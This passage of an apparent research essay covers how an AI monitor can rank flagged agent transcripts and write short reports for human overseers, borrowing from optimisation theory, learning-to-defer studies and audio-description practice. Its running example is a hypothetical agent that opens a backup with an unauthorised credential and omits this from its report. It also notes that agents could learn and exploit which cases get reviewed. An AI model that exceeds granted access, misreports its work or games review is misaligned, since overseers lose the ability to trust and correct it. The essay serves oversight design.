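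Finding the best set is hard when cases overlap, because there are so many combinations to compare. A simple alternative is the greedy method, which picks the case that adds the most, recalculates what every other case would now add, and repeats. A 1978 theorem, restated in the survey *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026), guarantees that this method gets at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

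Suppose the overseer has time for $K$ cases of equal length. At any point there is a gap between the value collected so far and the value of the best possible set. Adding all $K$ cases from the best set would close that gap, so at least one of them must close at least $1/K$ of it. The greedy method picks a case that does at least as well, so each pick leaves at most $1 - 1/K$ of the gap. After $K$ picks, at most $(1 - 1/K)^K$ of the original gap is left, which is always less than 37%.

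The guarantee depends on several conditions, and monitoring can violate all of them. Reviewing an extra case must never reduce the total, but it can if the extra work tires the reviewer, as in Turan's model. Returns must also diminish, but some alerts are worth more together than apart. One agent reading a password and another uploading a file may each look harmless, while the pair looks like theft. If returns diminish only approximately, the guarantee weakens to $1 - e^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is 1 when the condition holds exactly and lower otherwise. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the guarantee is 39%.

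All cases must also take the same time. If the overseer in the example had only 25 minutes, a monitor choosing by value per minute would pick C and B, leaving too little time for any other case, and prevent 16 units. Picking B and E would prevent 20. The loss can be much larger. With a budget of exactly 30 minutes, the monitor could pick a one-minute case worth 2 units and then have too little time for a 30-minute case worth 30.

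The standard repair is to compare the greedy set with the best single case and take whichever is better. *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization has approximation ratio exactly β* (Baliga, Xie and Byju, 2026) proves that this always gets at least 42.9% of the best value, and that no higher guarantee is possible for this method. The monitor has to skip any case that doesn't fit and continue down the list; if it stops there, the guarantee falls to 35.8%. Low guarantees come from cases that use up a large part of the budget. If no case takes more than 15 minutes of an eight-hour day, the paper's bound for small cases works out to 62%, even without the repair.

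These are worst cases, and a greedy queue will usually do better. They are also relative to the best queue anyone could build from the same estimates, so they offer no protection if the estimates are wrong.

A monitor can do much of this by grouping alerts about the same event before ranking them. Grouping alone would have saved a lot of reading at the supercomputing centre, where one break-in set off more than a thousand alerts. But it can also hide an attack, since a malicious action that resembles forty harmless ones may end up in their group. Picking one transcript at random from each group for the overseer to read would at least prevent an attacker from predicting which one it will be.

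### Reviewers with costs, limits and fatigue

Computer scientists have studied a related problem called "learning to defer", in which a system decides some cases itself, passes the others to people, and learns from past decisions who is more likely to be right about which case. How well a system chooses which cases to pass on can matter more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

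Most early methods ignored the limits on people's time, so if one expert was the best judge of every case, the ideal solution was to send that expert everything. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called DeCCaF that accounts for these limits. One model estimates the chance that a case is fraudulent, and another estimates the chance that each reviewer would judge it correctly. Training gives more weight to costly mistakes. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once without exceeding any reviewer's capacity.

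In tests on bank account applications with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average. It clearly beat assigning cases at random in five of six scenarios. In the sixth, where a missed fraud cost about 88 times as much as a false alarm, it did no better than random assignment, and its estimates of which analyst would be right were worse than guesses. This is discouraging for AI monitoring, where a missed case can also do far more harm than a false alarm.

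DeCCaF limits how many cases each person gets, but assumes that the last case is as easy to judge as the first. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) removed that assumption in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their method, FALCON, counts the cases a person has already handled in the session. It learns by trial and error when to pass on another one, with penalties if the person's total goes above or below set limits. The simulated reviewers improve over the first few cases and then get worse, slowly at first and then quickly.

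FALCON was more accurate than four earlier methods on all four sets of images tested. On one set, the researchers also varied how quickly reviewers tired. Averaged over all the ways of dividing the work between person and machine, FALCON beat the next best method by 0.8 percentage points when reviewers hardly tired, 3.8 under normal fatigue and 5.0 under rapid fatigue. These figures are for versions trained on the same fatigue pattern they were tested on.

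Zhang and colleagues also tested FALCON using a fatigue pattern measured in real people. In a 1997 study of mammogram readers, the share of cases they correctly recalled for further examination fell from 78% to 66% over 100 continuous readings. FALCON again beat the other methods, but the reviewers were still simulated, and the simulation treated every case as equally tiring.

An AI monitor could borrow the main ideas by planning a whole batch at once and avoiding assigning hard cases at the end of a shift. The training would be harder to borrow because both methods learn from past cases with known answers. A bank usually finds out eventually whether an account was fraudulent, but a company may never find out whether an agent's odd behaviour did any harm. Turan leaves to future work a policy that escalates cases by the expected benefit of review, given the attention that remains. Nobody seems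 to have tested such a policy with people who oversee AI agents.

### When the estimates are wrong

In the five-case example, E and A both take 15 minutes, and E is the better choice only if its chance of harm is above 2.25%. The monitor estimated 5%. To tell 5% from 1%, a company might need a hundred similar cases with known outcomes, and even then it would be comparing about five harmful cases with one. It won't have that many cases for rare and serious kinds of harm.

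Wrongly choosing A is worse than wrongly choosing E. If the true chance is 1%, choosing E leaves the company 2.5 units worse off than choosing A. If the true chance is 5%, choosing A leaves the company 5.5 units worse off than choosing E. When a monitor is unsure about a case with a large possible loss, it should therefore lean towards sending it to the overseer.

A company can also improve its estimates as it goes. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) describes a method for dividing human checks among tasks when nobody knows in advance where they will help most. The method uses each check both to correct the AI's predictions and to decide where to send the next one. It was as accurate as an even division with up to 22.7% fewer checks in one comparison and up to 4.5% fewer in another. These savings are useful but modest, and they concern the accuracy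 of statistical estimates, which is easier to measure than harm from agents.

More data won't settle what counts as harm. The three AI personas in Turan's study reached only moderate agreement on which actions were risky, with a kappa of 0.52 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). The cautious persona and the strict rule-follower agreed fairly well with each other (0.71), while the pragmatic persona agreed less with either (0.42 and 0.47). That difference would be expected from a model told to be pragmatic, and it doesn't show how much real reviewers would disagree. Real reviewers might well disagree about how much risk is acceptable too, but they would have to be asked to find out.

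The losses assigned to different errors can by themselves determine which cases a monitor escalates. Turan set the loss from letting through an action that should be blocked at 50, and the loss from a false alarm at 1. With those values, escalating any action with more than a 2% chance of being in the worst category reduces the expected loss, and the policy with the lowest loss was to escalate almost everything. This calculation left out the reviewer's fatigue, and a fixed loss for false alarms is misleading when time is short. The actual loss from a false alarm is the harm the overseer would have prevented in the same minutes, which rises as the queue gets longer.

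The people responsible for the company's risks, not the monitor or whoever is on shift, should therefore set the losses in advance. How bad it is to expose a customer's records, compared with a day without service, depends on what the company values. If two managers give very different answers, the company can run the ranking with both and see which cases change places. The top of the queue will often be the same.

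The hardest problem is harm that nobody has thought of. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers build agents to work flexibly, without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list all their possible failures in advance. A monitor that ranks cases by their resemblance to known dangers will give a new kind of failure a low $p$. The overseer then never sees it, so the company records no harm of that kind and has no reason to raise the estimate in the next version of the ranking. An agent that learns which cases get reviewed could also exploit this gap.

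### Tiers

When estimates are bad, a company can rely on them less. It can sort actions into tiers by how much damage they could do and how easily someone could undo it, and give each tier its own rule for review. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that includes AI companies and research groups, recommends this in *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* for deciding how closely to monitor an agent. In its examples, high-stakes agents handle sensitive personal data or alter critical code, while low-stakes agents schedule meetings or summarise text. It counts sending money, deleting records and sending messages as irreversible, and actions in a test environment as reversible. It also considers the agent's design, because an agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions can fail in less obvious ways than one that follows a fixed procedure.

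*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to human review. Automatic rules handle low-risk, reversible actions, while people review actions that are irreversible, high-impact or new, and those the system has low confidence in. The framework sets a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer in each tier, so that minor cases can't use up the time needed for serious ones.

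Tiers' main advantage is that they depend on facts that are fairly easy to check. A monitor can usually tell whether a command deletes a file, but has much more trouble estimating whether the agent meant harm. Tiers also protect cases like E, which a small error in $p$ could push out of the queue. Srikumar and Nguyen add that companies currently choose what to monitor based on their engineering budgets, and compare this to a hospital choosing which patients to monitor based on the price of the sensors.

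But the top tier can easily become too large, because agents delete files and send messages all day. If 500 of the 1,009 daily flags concern irreversible actions, the tier doesn't help the monitor choose 80 of them, so it still needs to rank the cases within the tier by value per minute. A simple rule can also misjudge which actions are reversible. It would call opening a backup reversible because nothing on the disk changes, but if the agent passes on what it read, nobody can take that back.

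An irreversible action has a larger $L$ because nobody can repair the damage. But once the agent has carried it out, $h$ is lower because the overseer can only prevent further harm. Irreversible actions therefore belong at the top of the queue mainly when the monitor can hold them until someone has reviewed them, so the decision also depends on how much harm the delay would do.

### Keeping some places for chance

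Tiers don't solve the problem of unknown dangers, because someone still has to decide in advance which actions are serious. The simplest protection is to reserve some of the overseer's reviews for cases drawn at random, including some that the monitor did not flag. Every case then has some chance of reaching a person, however the monitor ranks it, so an agent can't be sure of avoiding review by learning how the ranking works.

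Random cases mostly help a company check its own estimates, because the ranking did not choose them. The company shouldn't expect them to catch much harm directly. Suppose it reserves 8 of the 80 daily places for random cases. If it draws them from all 100,000 transcripts, of which 10 are harmful, the overseer will see a harmful one about once every 1,250 days. Drawing them from the flags that the ranking passed over would raise that to at most about once every two weeks.

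Reserving time for random cases is a bigger sacrifice when the overseer has less time. In the 30-minute example, reserving five minutes reduces the loss prevented from 26 units to at most 20, because the best set of cases no longer fits in the remaining 25 minutes. Over a full day, eight random cases displace only the eight lowest-ranked cases in the queue. A small team with an hour a day might review its random cases in one session a week.

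Alves and colleagues suggest random cases for a different reason. If a system sends the hardest cases to the best reviewer, that reviewer's record will look worse than a colleague's. A random sample lets the company compare them fairly and provides fresh data when reviewers change their habits. They did not test the suggestion or say how many cases it would take. A tenth of the day is a guess, but a company could reasonably start there and reserve more if the random cases keep turning up problems the ranking put near the bottom.

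## How do audio describers choose what to say in a short gap?

Once a case is in the overseer's queue, the monitor must decide what to say about it in a report that the overseer may spend only a minute on. Audio describers make similar choices hundreds of times per film.

Many of audio describers' rules appear in ITC (2000), guidance from the Independent Television Commission, which then regulated commercial television in the UK. It draws mostly on studies by Audetel, a European consortium, between 1992 and 1995. Audetel surveyed blind and partially sighted people, showed described programmes to 200 of them, ran a focus group, and broadcast several hours of described television a week during a trial in 1994. These studies mainly collected opinions, which often conflicted, so the ITC offers guidelines with "no absolute rules".

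### How a description is made

A describer starts by getting to know the whole programme. The ITC suggests that beginners first listen to the dialogue and sound effects without the picture, to find out where the programme is hard to follow. Then they watch it with the picture, work out who everyone is, look up specialist terms, and check the script if the production company can send one.

Next, the describer finds the gaps in the dialogue and drafts a description for each, cutting whatever doesn't fit. An editor or senior describer reviews the draft. The describer rehearses it several times, because many people read more slowly when recording. After recording it, the describer listens back for mistakes. A two-hour film can take up to 60 hours to describe. *Basic Instinct* needed 300 descriptions and took a working week.

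Some teams now include a blind writer. For *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)*, Venugopalan, Tan and colleagues (2026) had pairs of professionals, one sighted and one blind, describe 433 YouTube videos. The sighted writer drafted the descriptions and fitted them into the pauses, and the blind writer then listened to the whole result to check that it made sense without the picture. The teams had rejected another 92 videos because the soundtracks left no room for description.

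The people designing a monitor could easily copy the practice of listening without the picture by looking only at what the overseer would have without the monitor's report. For the database job, the overseer would have an instruction to move the database and a message reporting success, and would conclude that nothing unusual happened. The report has to correct that belief. The blind writer's check would also work. Someone who hasn't seen the transcript would read the report and explain what they think the agent did. If they think the agent had permission to open the backup, the report needs rewriting. A monitor can't reject a case for being hard to summarise, but it can tell the overseer that the case needs a full reading.

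The guidelines make describers' choices seem better understood than they are. *A cognitive approach to audio description* (Holsanova, 2022) reports that most research analyses finished scripts and that few studies have followed describers as they make decisions. The rules below are therefore what experienced people recommend, which may differ from what they do.

### Six seconds of *Hear My Song*

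The ITC gives an example from the opening of the film *Hear My Song*, where a boy waits in a hospital to see his dying mother. A description written with no time limit runs to 61 words. The gap lasts six seconds, so the describer cuts it to 17: "In black and white flashback a boy aged six sits on a bench in ...".

| Detail | Kept? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Black and white flashback | Yes | Places the scene in time |
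| A boy aged six | Yes | Identifies the person, whose age the listener can't hear |
| A bench in a hospital corridor | Yes | Places the scene |
| Stark, whitewashed Victorian walls | No | "Hospital corridor" already gives the setting |
| Brown hair and freckles | No | Nothing in the scene depends on them |
| School uniform, and the game he is playing | No | They add colour but aren't essential |
| A stout nurse in a starched uniform | No | She speaks straight afterwards, and the next description mentions her |

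The boy's name is in neither version, because the nurse asks whether he is Micky O'Neill. (The ITC explains the choices about his age, the place, his name, the uniform and the game. The other reasons follow from its general rules.)

A monitor could cut a report in the same way. Suppose its first draft says that the agent moved the database overnight in 412 steps, copied 38 tables, checked the row counts, restarted the service twice, opened a backup at step 231 with a credential it had found in a settings file, and reported success without mentioning the backup. A shorter version might be: "At step 231, the agent moving the customer database opened a backup with a credential nobody had given it, and left this out of its final message." The monitor can drop the tables, row counts and restarts because any database move involves them, and the success because the agent has already reported it.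 The settings file is harder to cut because the overseer could use that detail to find the exposed credential, so the monitor should restore it first if there is room.

The film's audio description leaves out the most important fact in the scene, that the boy's mother is dying, because the film is about to reveal it. The ITC tells describers never to give away the plot, but a monitor should tell the overseer such a fact immediately.

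### What to keep and what to leave out

The details kept in *Hear My Song* answer the questions that the ITC puts first: when, where, who and what. Even a single word, such as "Upstairs", gives the listener a starting point. For a monitor, the equivalents are the time, the system, the agent and the action. "Who" needs particular care. The ITC gives the example of a film scene with several men, where a listener who hears that "he" jumps into a car can't tell which man it is. Similarly, if three agents share the database job, an overseer can't tell from "it opened a backup" which agent did so.

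Describers leave out what the listener can already hear, such as a ringing telephone or a car screeching to a halt. But listeners disagree about what is obvious. In another scene from *Hear My Song*, the description adds "She dies" after a woman's last rasping breath. Some people in a blind audience thought this was unnecessary, while others thought it made the moment more dramatic.

An overseer already has the agent's instructions and final message, much as a blind viewer already has the soundtrack. A monitor needn't repeat them, but it can't assume that the message is true. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of people using an agent that browses the web. In one case, the agent's log recorded three items added to a shopping cart, and the user believed it, although the cart held only two.

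According to Netflix's *Audio Description Style Guide v2.5*, describers should convey facial expressions and reactions especially when they contradict the dialogue, and can omit them when they match it. A monitor should likewise prioritize actions that differ from the agent's account of them. In the database case, that means reporting the backup and the credential.

The Described and Captioned Media Program (DCMP), an American service that provides accessible educational videos, advises describers to give the general context first and then the details. The ITC shows how much time this can save by replacing a long list of details, including lavender bushes and china spaniels, with a brief description of a comfortable, book-lined drawing room in an 18th-century country house. A monitor could begin with "The agent used access that nobody had given it" and then mention the backup and the settings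 file.

General wording such as "one unusual file access" can also hide the problem. Netflix asks describers to be as specific as possible without guessing. If they can't tell which herb a chef is chopping, they should say "herbs" rather than "parsley". By the same rule, a monitor should write "a credential nobody had given it" rather than "a stolen credential", unless it has evidence of theft.

Some small details matter only later. If a knife on a kitchen table is later used as a murder weapon, the ITC wants the describer to mention it, but subtly, because that is how a sighted viewer would notice it. Sometimes a detail has to wait for a gap. In *The Silence of the Lambs*, there is no time to say that Hannibal Lecter is stealing a pen from his jailer, Chilton, so the describer waits for a convenient moment and says that Chilton "fumbles for the pen he last had in Hannibal's cell".

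In the database case, the credential in the settings file is like the knife. Suppose the agent first read that file at step 88. Reading it was harmless and wasn't worth reporting on its own, but once the agent has used the credential, the monitor should mention step 88. To do this, it has to keep a record of small facts it hasn't reported. It can be direct about them, since the overseer gains nothing from suspense.

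The most useful test comes from DCMP's *Description Key*, which asks describers to include actions and details that would "confuse or mislead the audience if omitted". A monitor could remove each detail from its draft and predict what the overseer would then believe. If the report doesn't mention the credential, opening a backup looks like part of the job. The overseer may also assume that the agent disclosed what it did unless the report says otherwise. The test can also protect the agent from unfair suspicion. If the agent only compared some row counts and closed the backup, leaving that out could make an innocent shortcut look like theft.

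Netflix says its goal is to convey "plot-critical and/or character-integral information" that a blind viewer would otherwise miss. For a monitor, plot-critical facts are those that could change what the overseer does next, such as the use of the credential. Character-integral facts show how the agent tends to behave. The agent's silence about the backup may make no difference tonight, but it suggests that the company shouldn't rely on this agent's final messages. A monitor that reported only plot-critical facts could miss a habit that shows up in many harmless cases.

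An older method for summarising AI behaviour has a formula for something close to "plot-critical". *From Actions to Words* (2025) describes HIGHLIGHTS, which picks moments from an agent's simulated runs to show to people. It works with agents that estimate $Q(s,a)$, the future reward they expect if they take action $a$ in situation $s$. The importance of a situation is the difference between the best and worst actions available:

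$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

If the best action has an expected reward of 10 and the worst has −90, the importance is 100. If every action leads to about the same result, the importance is close to zero. HIGHLIGHTS shows the most important moments with a few steps around each, and a later version avoids showing several similar moments.

By this measure, step 231 matters because asking the backup's owner and opening the backup could lead to very different results, while choosing a name for a temporary folder hardly matters. But the estimates are the agent's own, so a danger the agent doesn't recognise gets a low score. Language-model agents also don't usually produce such estimates, so a monitor would have to make them itself.

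### Describing people by their part in the story

A listener builds up a picture of a character over a whole film, so describers have to plan what to reveal and when. Gert Vercauteren, a translation researcher at the University of Antwerp, proposed a method that starts from the purpose of the description, which is to let a blind audience follow and enjoy the same story. The describer then analyses what each character contributes to that story and what the audience can't get from the soundtrack.

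The describer looks at a character's appearance, speech and behaviour, and thoughts and feelings. When a character first appears, the describer concentrates on features that will help the listener recognise them later. After that, a scene may repeat what the listener knows, add a new trait, or show a change. Vercauteren recommends including changes whenever possible, even ones that seem trivial, because they often drive the story. The describer also tracks how characters relate to each other and to places. Characters need more description if they have more traits, develop more, or reveal more of their inner lives.

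Once listeners know these relationships, a few words can remind them of a lot. *The Hours* moves between different periods, and "Back in New York" is enough to tell listeners that they are with Clarissa Vaughan in 2001, which leaves time to describe something new.

A monitor could describe an agent in much the same way. Its first report would give the agent's job and permissions, and later reports would concentrate on changes. If the agent has moved thirty databases without opening a backup, the first time it opens one deserves more words than another successful move. The relationship between the agent and the backup's owner matters more than the size of the file. Shorthand such as "the billing migration again" would also save words, but it only works for an overseer who has read the earlier reports, and someone just starting a shift may not have.

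Vercauteren describes the method as purely theoretical and calls for tests of whether it helps describers or their audiences. It is a sensible way to organise the choice of what to say, but there is no evidence yet that it leads to better choices.

### Where the comparison fails

Describers know how a film ends when they choose what to say, but they don't have this advantage with live events. The ITC considers it impractical to add description to live sport that already has a commentator, since nobody can know when the commentator will speak or what they will say. A monitor that follows an agent live has a similar problem. A monitor that reads the finished transcript can see how the job ended, but not what happened afterwards. If someone misuses the backup three weeks later, the evidence will be in another transcript or won't be recorded at all.

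Film directors also show describers what matters. The ITC advises against trying to identify animals in the far distance in a nature film, because the film-makers would have shown them in close-up if they were important. Nobody has arranged an agent's transcript to show an audience what matters. Renaming a folder and opening someone else's backup may take one line each. The agent's own comments are the nearest guide to what is important, and they may focus on the renaming rather than the backup.

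Describers who are unsure about something in a film can watch it again or ask the people who made it. When a woman got out of a car in the police series *The Bill*, the describers checked with the production office that she was a regular character and that her identity wasn't meant to be a secret. A monitor can't rely on the equivalent checks, because an agent may leave its reasons out of the transcript or write false ones, and may lie again when asked. The monitor should therefore check important claims against records that the agent can't edit, such as the backup server's access log.

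The biggest difference is that a listener follows a story, while an overseer has to make a decision. Mitchell and colleagues write that people who use agents must, besides doing their own work, give permission, check accuracy, judge whether each step is safe and appropriate, and foresee the consequences. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, compares monitoring to detecting a signal. The overseer needs access to the relevant clues, and must notice them and judge how likely and how serious a problem is. That judgement also depends on how bad the overseer thinks a mistake or an intervention would be.

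A report therefore needs facts that no film description would include. For the database job, the overseer needs to know whether the credential still works, whether the agent is still running, and what would break if they stopped it. The selection rules can help a monitor explain what happened, but they don't cover these facts.

### Has anyone tried the rules on AI monitors?

No published study seems to have given audio describers' rules to an AI monitor and measured whether overseers then made better decisions. Research on how people oversee AI in real settings is only beginning, as Dhanorkar and colleagues point out, but experiments have tested parts of the question.

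Researchers have given the rules to AI models that write audio description. *VideoA11y* (Li, Padmanabhuni and colleagues, 2025) collected 154 guidelines from four professional sources, including Netflix and DCMP, and reduced them to 42 for use in a prompt. The resulting descriptions were better than those written by untrained people and about as good as those written by trained people. However, *VideoA11y* left out guidelines that depended on wider context, such as the one about including relationships that the story has already revealed. A monitor would need rules of that kind to connect step 88 with step 231.

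Venugopalan and colleagues tested what happens when time is limited too. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, four versions of a prompt for describing videos of about five minutes. With a simple request, the model left long silences and conveyed only 47% of the on-screen words it should have covered. Adding describers' rules raised this to 69%, but the descriptions would have taken 23% more time than all the silences combined, and they overlapped with speech for an average of 59 seconds per video.

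Telling the model when speech occurred reduced the overlap to 21 seconds. Telling it to measure each gap and write at most three words per second of silence reduced the overlap to 13 seconds. The professionals' descriptions overlapped for 7.5 seconds when the same synthetic voice read them. At three words per second, a six-second gap allows 18 words, one more than the ITC used for *Hear My Song*.

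Telling a monitor to report only what matters probably won't keep its reports short, so it also needs a word limit. The experiment is weaker evidence that the rules help a model find what matters, because an AI judge scored each description against an AI-made list of important events, and the score penalised trivial details but not the omission of important events. A monitor that left out the credential could score well on such a measure.

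In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI monitors can find the decisions that people need to check. In one part, they took 100 real coding sessions in which a user had objected to something the agent did, and cut off each record before the objection. Eight models then had to identify the decision that needed checking and point to the evidence. With the original record, the models' scores for identifying the decision ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 out of 1.

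Sun and colleagues also grouped the record into what the user asked for, what the agent did and how it responded. This usually helped, but the best score was still only 0.52. On average, three of the models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of cases for the shortest third of the original records, but in only 42% for the longest third. Stronger models would probably do better, but these results suggest that choosing the right facts is hard even when a monitor doesn't have to fit them into a short report.

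Other experiments tested what helps the reader. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people three kinds of summary of an agent's work. People recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Those who missed errors often said the process had looked reasonable. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the percentages are only a rough guide, but the result fits DCMP's test, because an assumption is the kind of detail that misleads people when a summary omits it. In six runs in the first study, for example, an agent comparing aquarium tickets couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only half of the users noticed.

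In *Self-Regression-Test* (2026), 18 software engineering students judged whether updates to an agent had preserved its earlier behaviour. Those given a short set of relevant checks alongside the changes wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected fewer updates. This supports giving reviewers selected evidence, although the checks came from software tests and were not based on audio description.

A company could test describers' rules by having one monitor report on the same transcripts with and without the rules, under the same word limit, and comparing what overseers decide. Overseers' confidence would again be a poor guide to whether the rules helped. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, a new display that included the list of requirements and assumptions raised accuracy only from 73% to 77%, too small a change to mean much, but average confidence among people who wrongly accepted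 an answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7.

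## Which omissions can people fill in, and which mislead them?

Even a good report on the database job leaves out nearly all of the job's 412 steps, and most of these omissions do no harm. An overseer who reads that the agent moved the database will correctly assume that it connected to both servers. Leaving out the connections is a recoverable omission, one that the audience can fill in from the information it has. But an overseer who reads only that the agent opened a backup will probably assume, wrongly, that it had permission. Leaving out the lack of permission is a misleading omission, one that leads the audience to a false conclusion it has no reason to question.

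Whether an omission is harmless or misleading, the overseer fills the gap with whatever usually happens. A monitor therefore can't recognise a misleading omission from the missing detail alone.

### What film audiences can work out

Audio describers routinely rely on this habit. Benecke (2014), in *Audiodeskription als partielle Translation*, calls audio description a partial translation because the describer puts the pictures into words but does not describe the sounds that listeners can recognise for themselves.

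Sabine Braun, a translation researcher at the University of Surrey, hypothesises that audiences can normally infer even the visual details that a describer seems to omit, using the dialogue, music, sound effects and the rest of the description. If so, listeners lose less than the word "partial" suggests.

According to Braun, in *Audio Description from a discourse perspective*, people follow a film by building a mental model of what is happening in each scene. They draw on the cues they get and what they already know, and revise the model as the film continues. Some cues settle what is happening, while others only confirm it, add to it or contradict it. An audio describer has to judge how much each cue contributes and whether the soundtrack contains another that would serve the same purpose.

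*Comparing human and automated approaches to visual storytelling* (Braun, Starr and Laaksonen, 2020) gives an example from the film *Frida*. A father posing for a family photograph jokes that he always wanted a son. Listeners can understand the joke because the audio describer has just told them that his daughter Frida has appeared in a man's grey suit. They probably couldn't have inferred the suit from anything else in the scene.

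Braun and Kim Starr tested the hypothesis on about 500 extracts from films with audio description and published the finished analysis in 2023. *Mind the gap. An investigation of omissions in audio description* (2019) outlines the method. The researchers listed the visual elements each extract needed to tell its story and checked which ones the describer had put into words. For each missing element, they looked for anything a listener could infer it from and identified the most likely source.

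They found that listeners could fill in omissions using cues from the same scene or from further away in the film. Listeners could also use common knowledge, or recognise a situation so familiar that a few details bring the rest to mind.

In *Mind the Gap*, Braun and Starr examine some of the omissions in detail. In *Pretty Woman*, a man offers a woman a strawberry, and the describer doesn't mention that there is a whole dish of them. Listeners can hear the clink of metal, and a moment later the describer mentions the lid of a silver salver, so they lose nothing. In *Extremely Loud and Incredibly Close*, a boy turns on the television, and the describer leaves out the headlines on the screen. Listeners still hear an answering machine give the date as September 11th and the time as 9:12 in the morning, and a man with an increasingly strained voice mention firemen. Most adults will know what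 has happened, but a child who has never heard of the attacks may not.

Other omissions are harder for listeners to fill in. When a couple break up over pancakes in *500 Days of Summer*, the audio describer mentions only that a waitress brings two plates and that Tom gets up. Listeners can hear some of the mood in the couple's voices. Braun and Starr list no sound or line that would reveal the shock on Tom's face as he leaves, though many listeners would probably guess it.

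In another film, a woman called Prudie is reading outside a school when a shadow falls across her book and someone asks her to rehearse lines with him. The describer doesn't identify him, so listeners who don't recognise his voice have to wait to find out who he is. They can't fill in the omission at that moment, but it doesn't mislead them, because they know his identity is missing.

Braun and Starr analysed scripts and films, and left it to later studies to ask listeners what they had understood. They also knew what was on the screen when they judged what listeners could infer, and a missing detail usually seems more obvious to someone who already knows it. Their study is good evidence that cues exist for many omissions, but not that listeners use them.

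*The effect of audio description on film comprehension* (Zengin Temırbek uulu, Sağın-Şimşek and Antonova-Ünlü, 2023) compared visually impaired and sighted people in Turkey. With audio description, the visually impaired participants understood and retold the events of a film as well as the sighted participants did, so whatever the describer left out didn't stop them from following the plot. But a result for a whole film doesn't show which omissions the audience filled in and which didn't matter.

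### When a sensible guess is wrong

Braun and colleagues draw on relevance theory, which holds that people stop interpreting a message once they find a meaning that seems relevant enough. This saves a lot of effort, and a sensible first guess is usually right, but when it is wrong, nothing prompts people to look again.

Braun describes a scene in *The Hours* where this could easily happen. Laura has breakfast with her husband and small son in a tidy house, and the couple talk about her pregnancy. The conversation suggests a happy family, but Laura's face, particularly her last look at her husband, suggests otherwise. A listener who isn't told about her face still has a scene that makes complete sense, so they have no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

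A report that the agent opened a backup makes just as much sense. A stranger report, such as one saying that the agent had opened the payroll system, would be safer in one respect, because the overseer would probably ask why. Monitors should therefore be especially careful with omissions that leave a coherent, ordinary account.

### Satisfied audiences can still be missing something

*Adding Audio Description* (Schmeidler and Kirchner, 2001) suggests that people may not feel dissatisfied when they have missed something. Schmeidler and Kirchner showed each of 111 legally blind adults in the Boston area two half-hour television science programmes, one with audio description and one without. One programme was fast-paced, with so much talk that it left little room for description. The other, about wild dogs in Africa, had a single narrator and long stretches in which the pictures conveyed the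 information.

Half of the viewing sessions had description for the first programme and half for the second, so everyone served as a comparison for someone else. All the participants answered the same 34 questions about the content, 14 drawn from the description and the rest from the narration.

For both programmes, people who heard the description got more answers right because they did better on the questions drawn from it. The researchers asked ten more questions by telephone a month or two later. Over both rounds, people who heard the description did significantly better on 14 of the 18 questions drawn from it, but on only 2 of the 26 drawn from the narration.

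Participants also rated each programme on six scales, such as confusing to clear and frustrating to satisfying. They rated the wild dog programme as more satisfying, informative and clear when they had heard the description. But for the fast-paced programme, the ratings did not differ significantly on any scale. People who had missed some of its facts found it about as satisfying and informative as people who had heard them.

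The ratings may have been similar for other reasons. On each question, around a third of participants gave the highest mark, which left little room for description to improve the score. The fast-paced programme also had less description to miss, and everyone saw it first. The researchers also assigned people to groups by when they could attend, not at random. Even so, the missing facts from that programme showed up in the answers to questions about content but not in the ratings. A company that asks overseers whether they are happy with a monitor's reports could likewise fail to notice missing facts.

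When asked about television in general, 93% of the participants thought they missed things that sighted people could see. But people who know that information is usually missing may still not notice a particular gap or allow for it.

### Why people don't allow for gaps

People might allow for an omission if they knew about it. Experiments have tested this by giving people anything from no warning to a full explanation of what was missing.

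In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) gave participants no warning of omissions. They asked 1,261 Americans to read about a school whose water supply was drying up and to recommend whether it should merge with another school. One group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate, and one neutral fact. Each of the other two groups read the neutral fact and the three arguments for only one side.

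People who read half of the arguments felt just as well informed and as competent to decide as people who read all of them. But their recommendations depended heavily on which half they had read. About 55% of the fully informed group recommended merging, compared with about 88% of those who read only arguments for it and 23% of those who read only arguments against it. The partly informed groups were also more confident, averaging 71 out of 100, compared with 65 for the fully informed group.

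Participants didn't notice the missing arguments because they had no way of knowing about them, and an overseer is often in the same position. When Gehlbach and colleagues gave some of the partly informed participants the remaining arguments, around a third changed their recommendation, and the final split was much the same as in the group that had read everything from the start. The case was fictional and few people would have had strong opinions about it, so an overseer who has trusted an agent for months may be harder to persuade.

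Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people more warning in a 1978 experiment. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes it and gives the figures. The experiment used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches, to show why a car might not start. The full version had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

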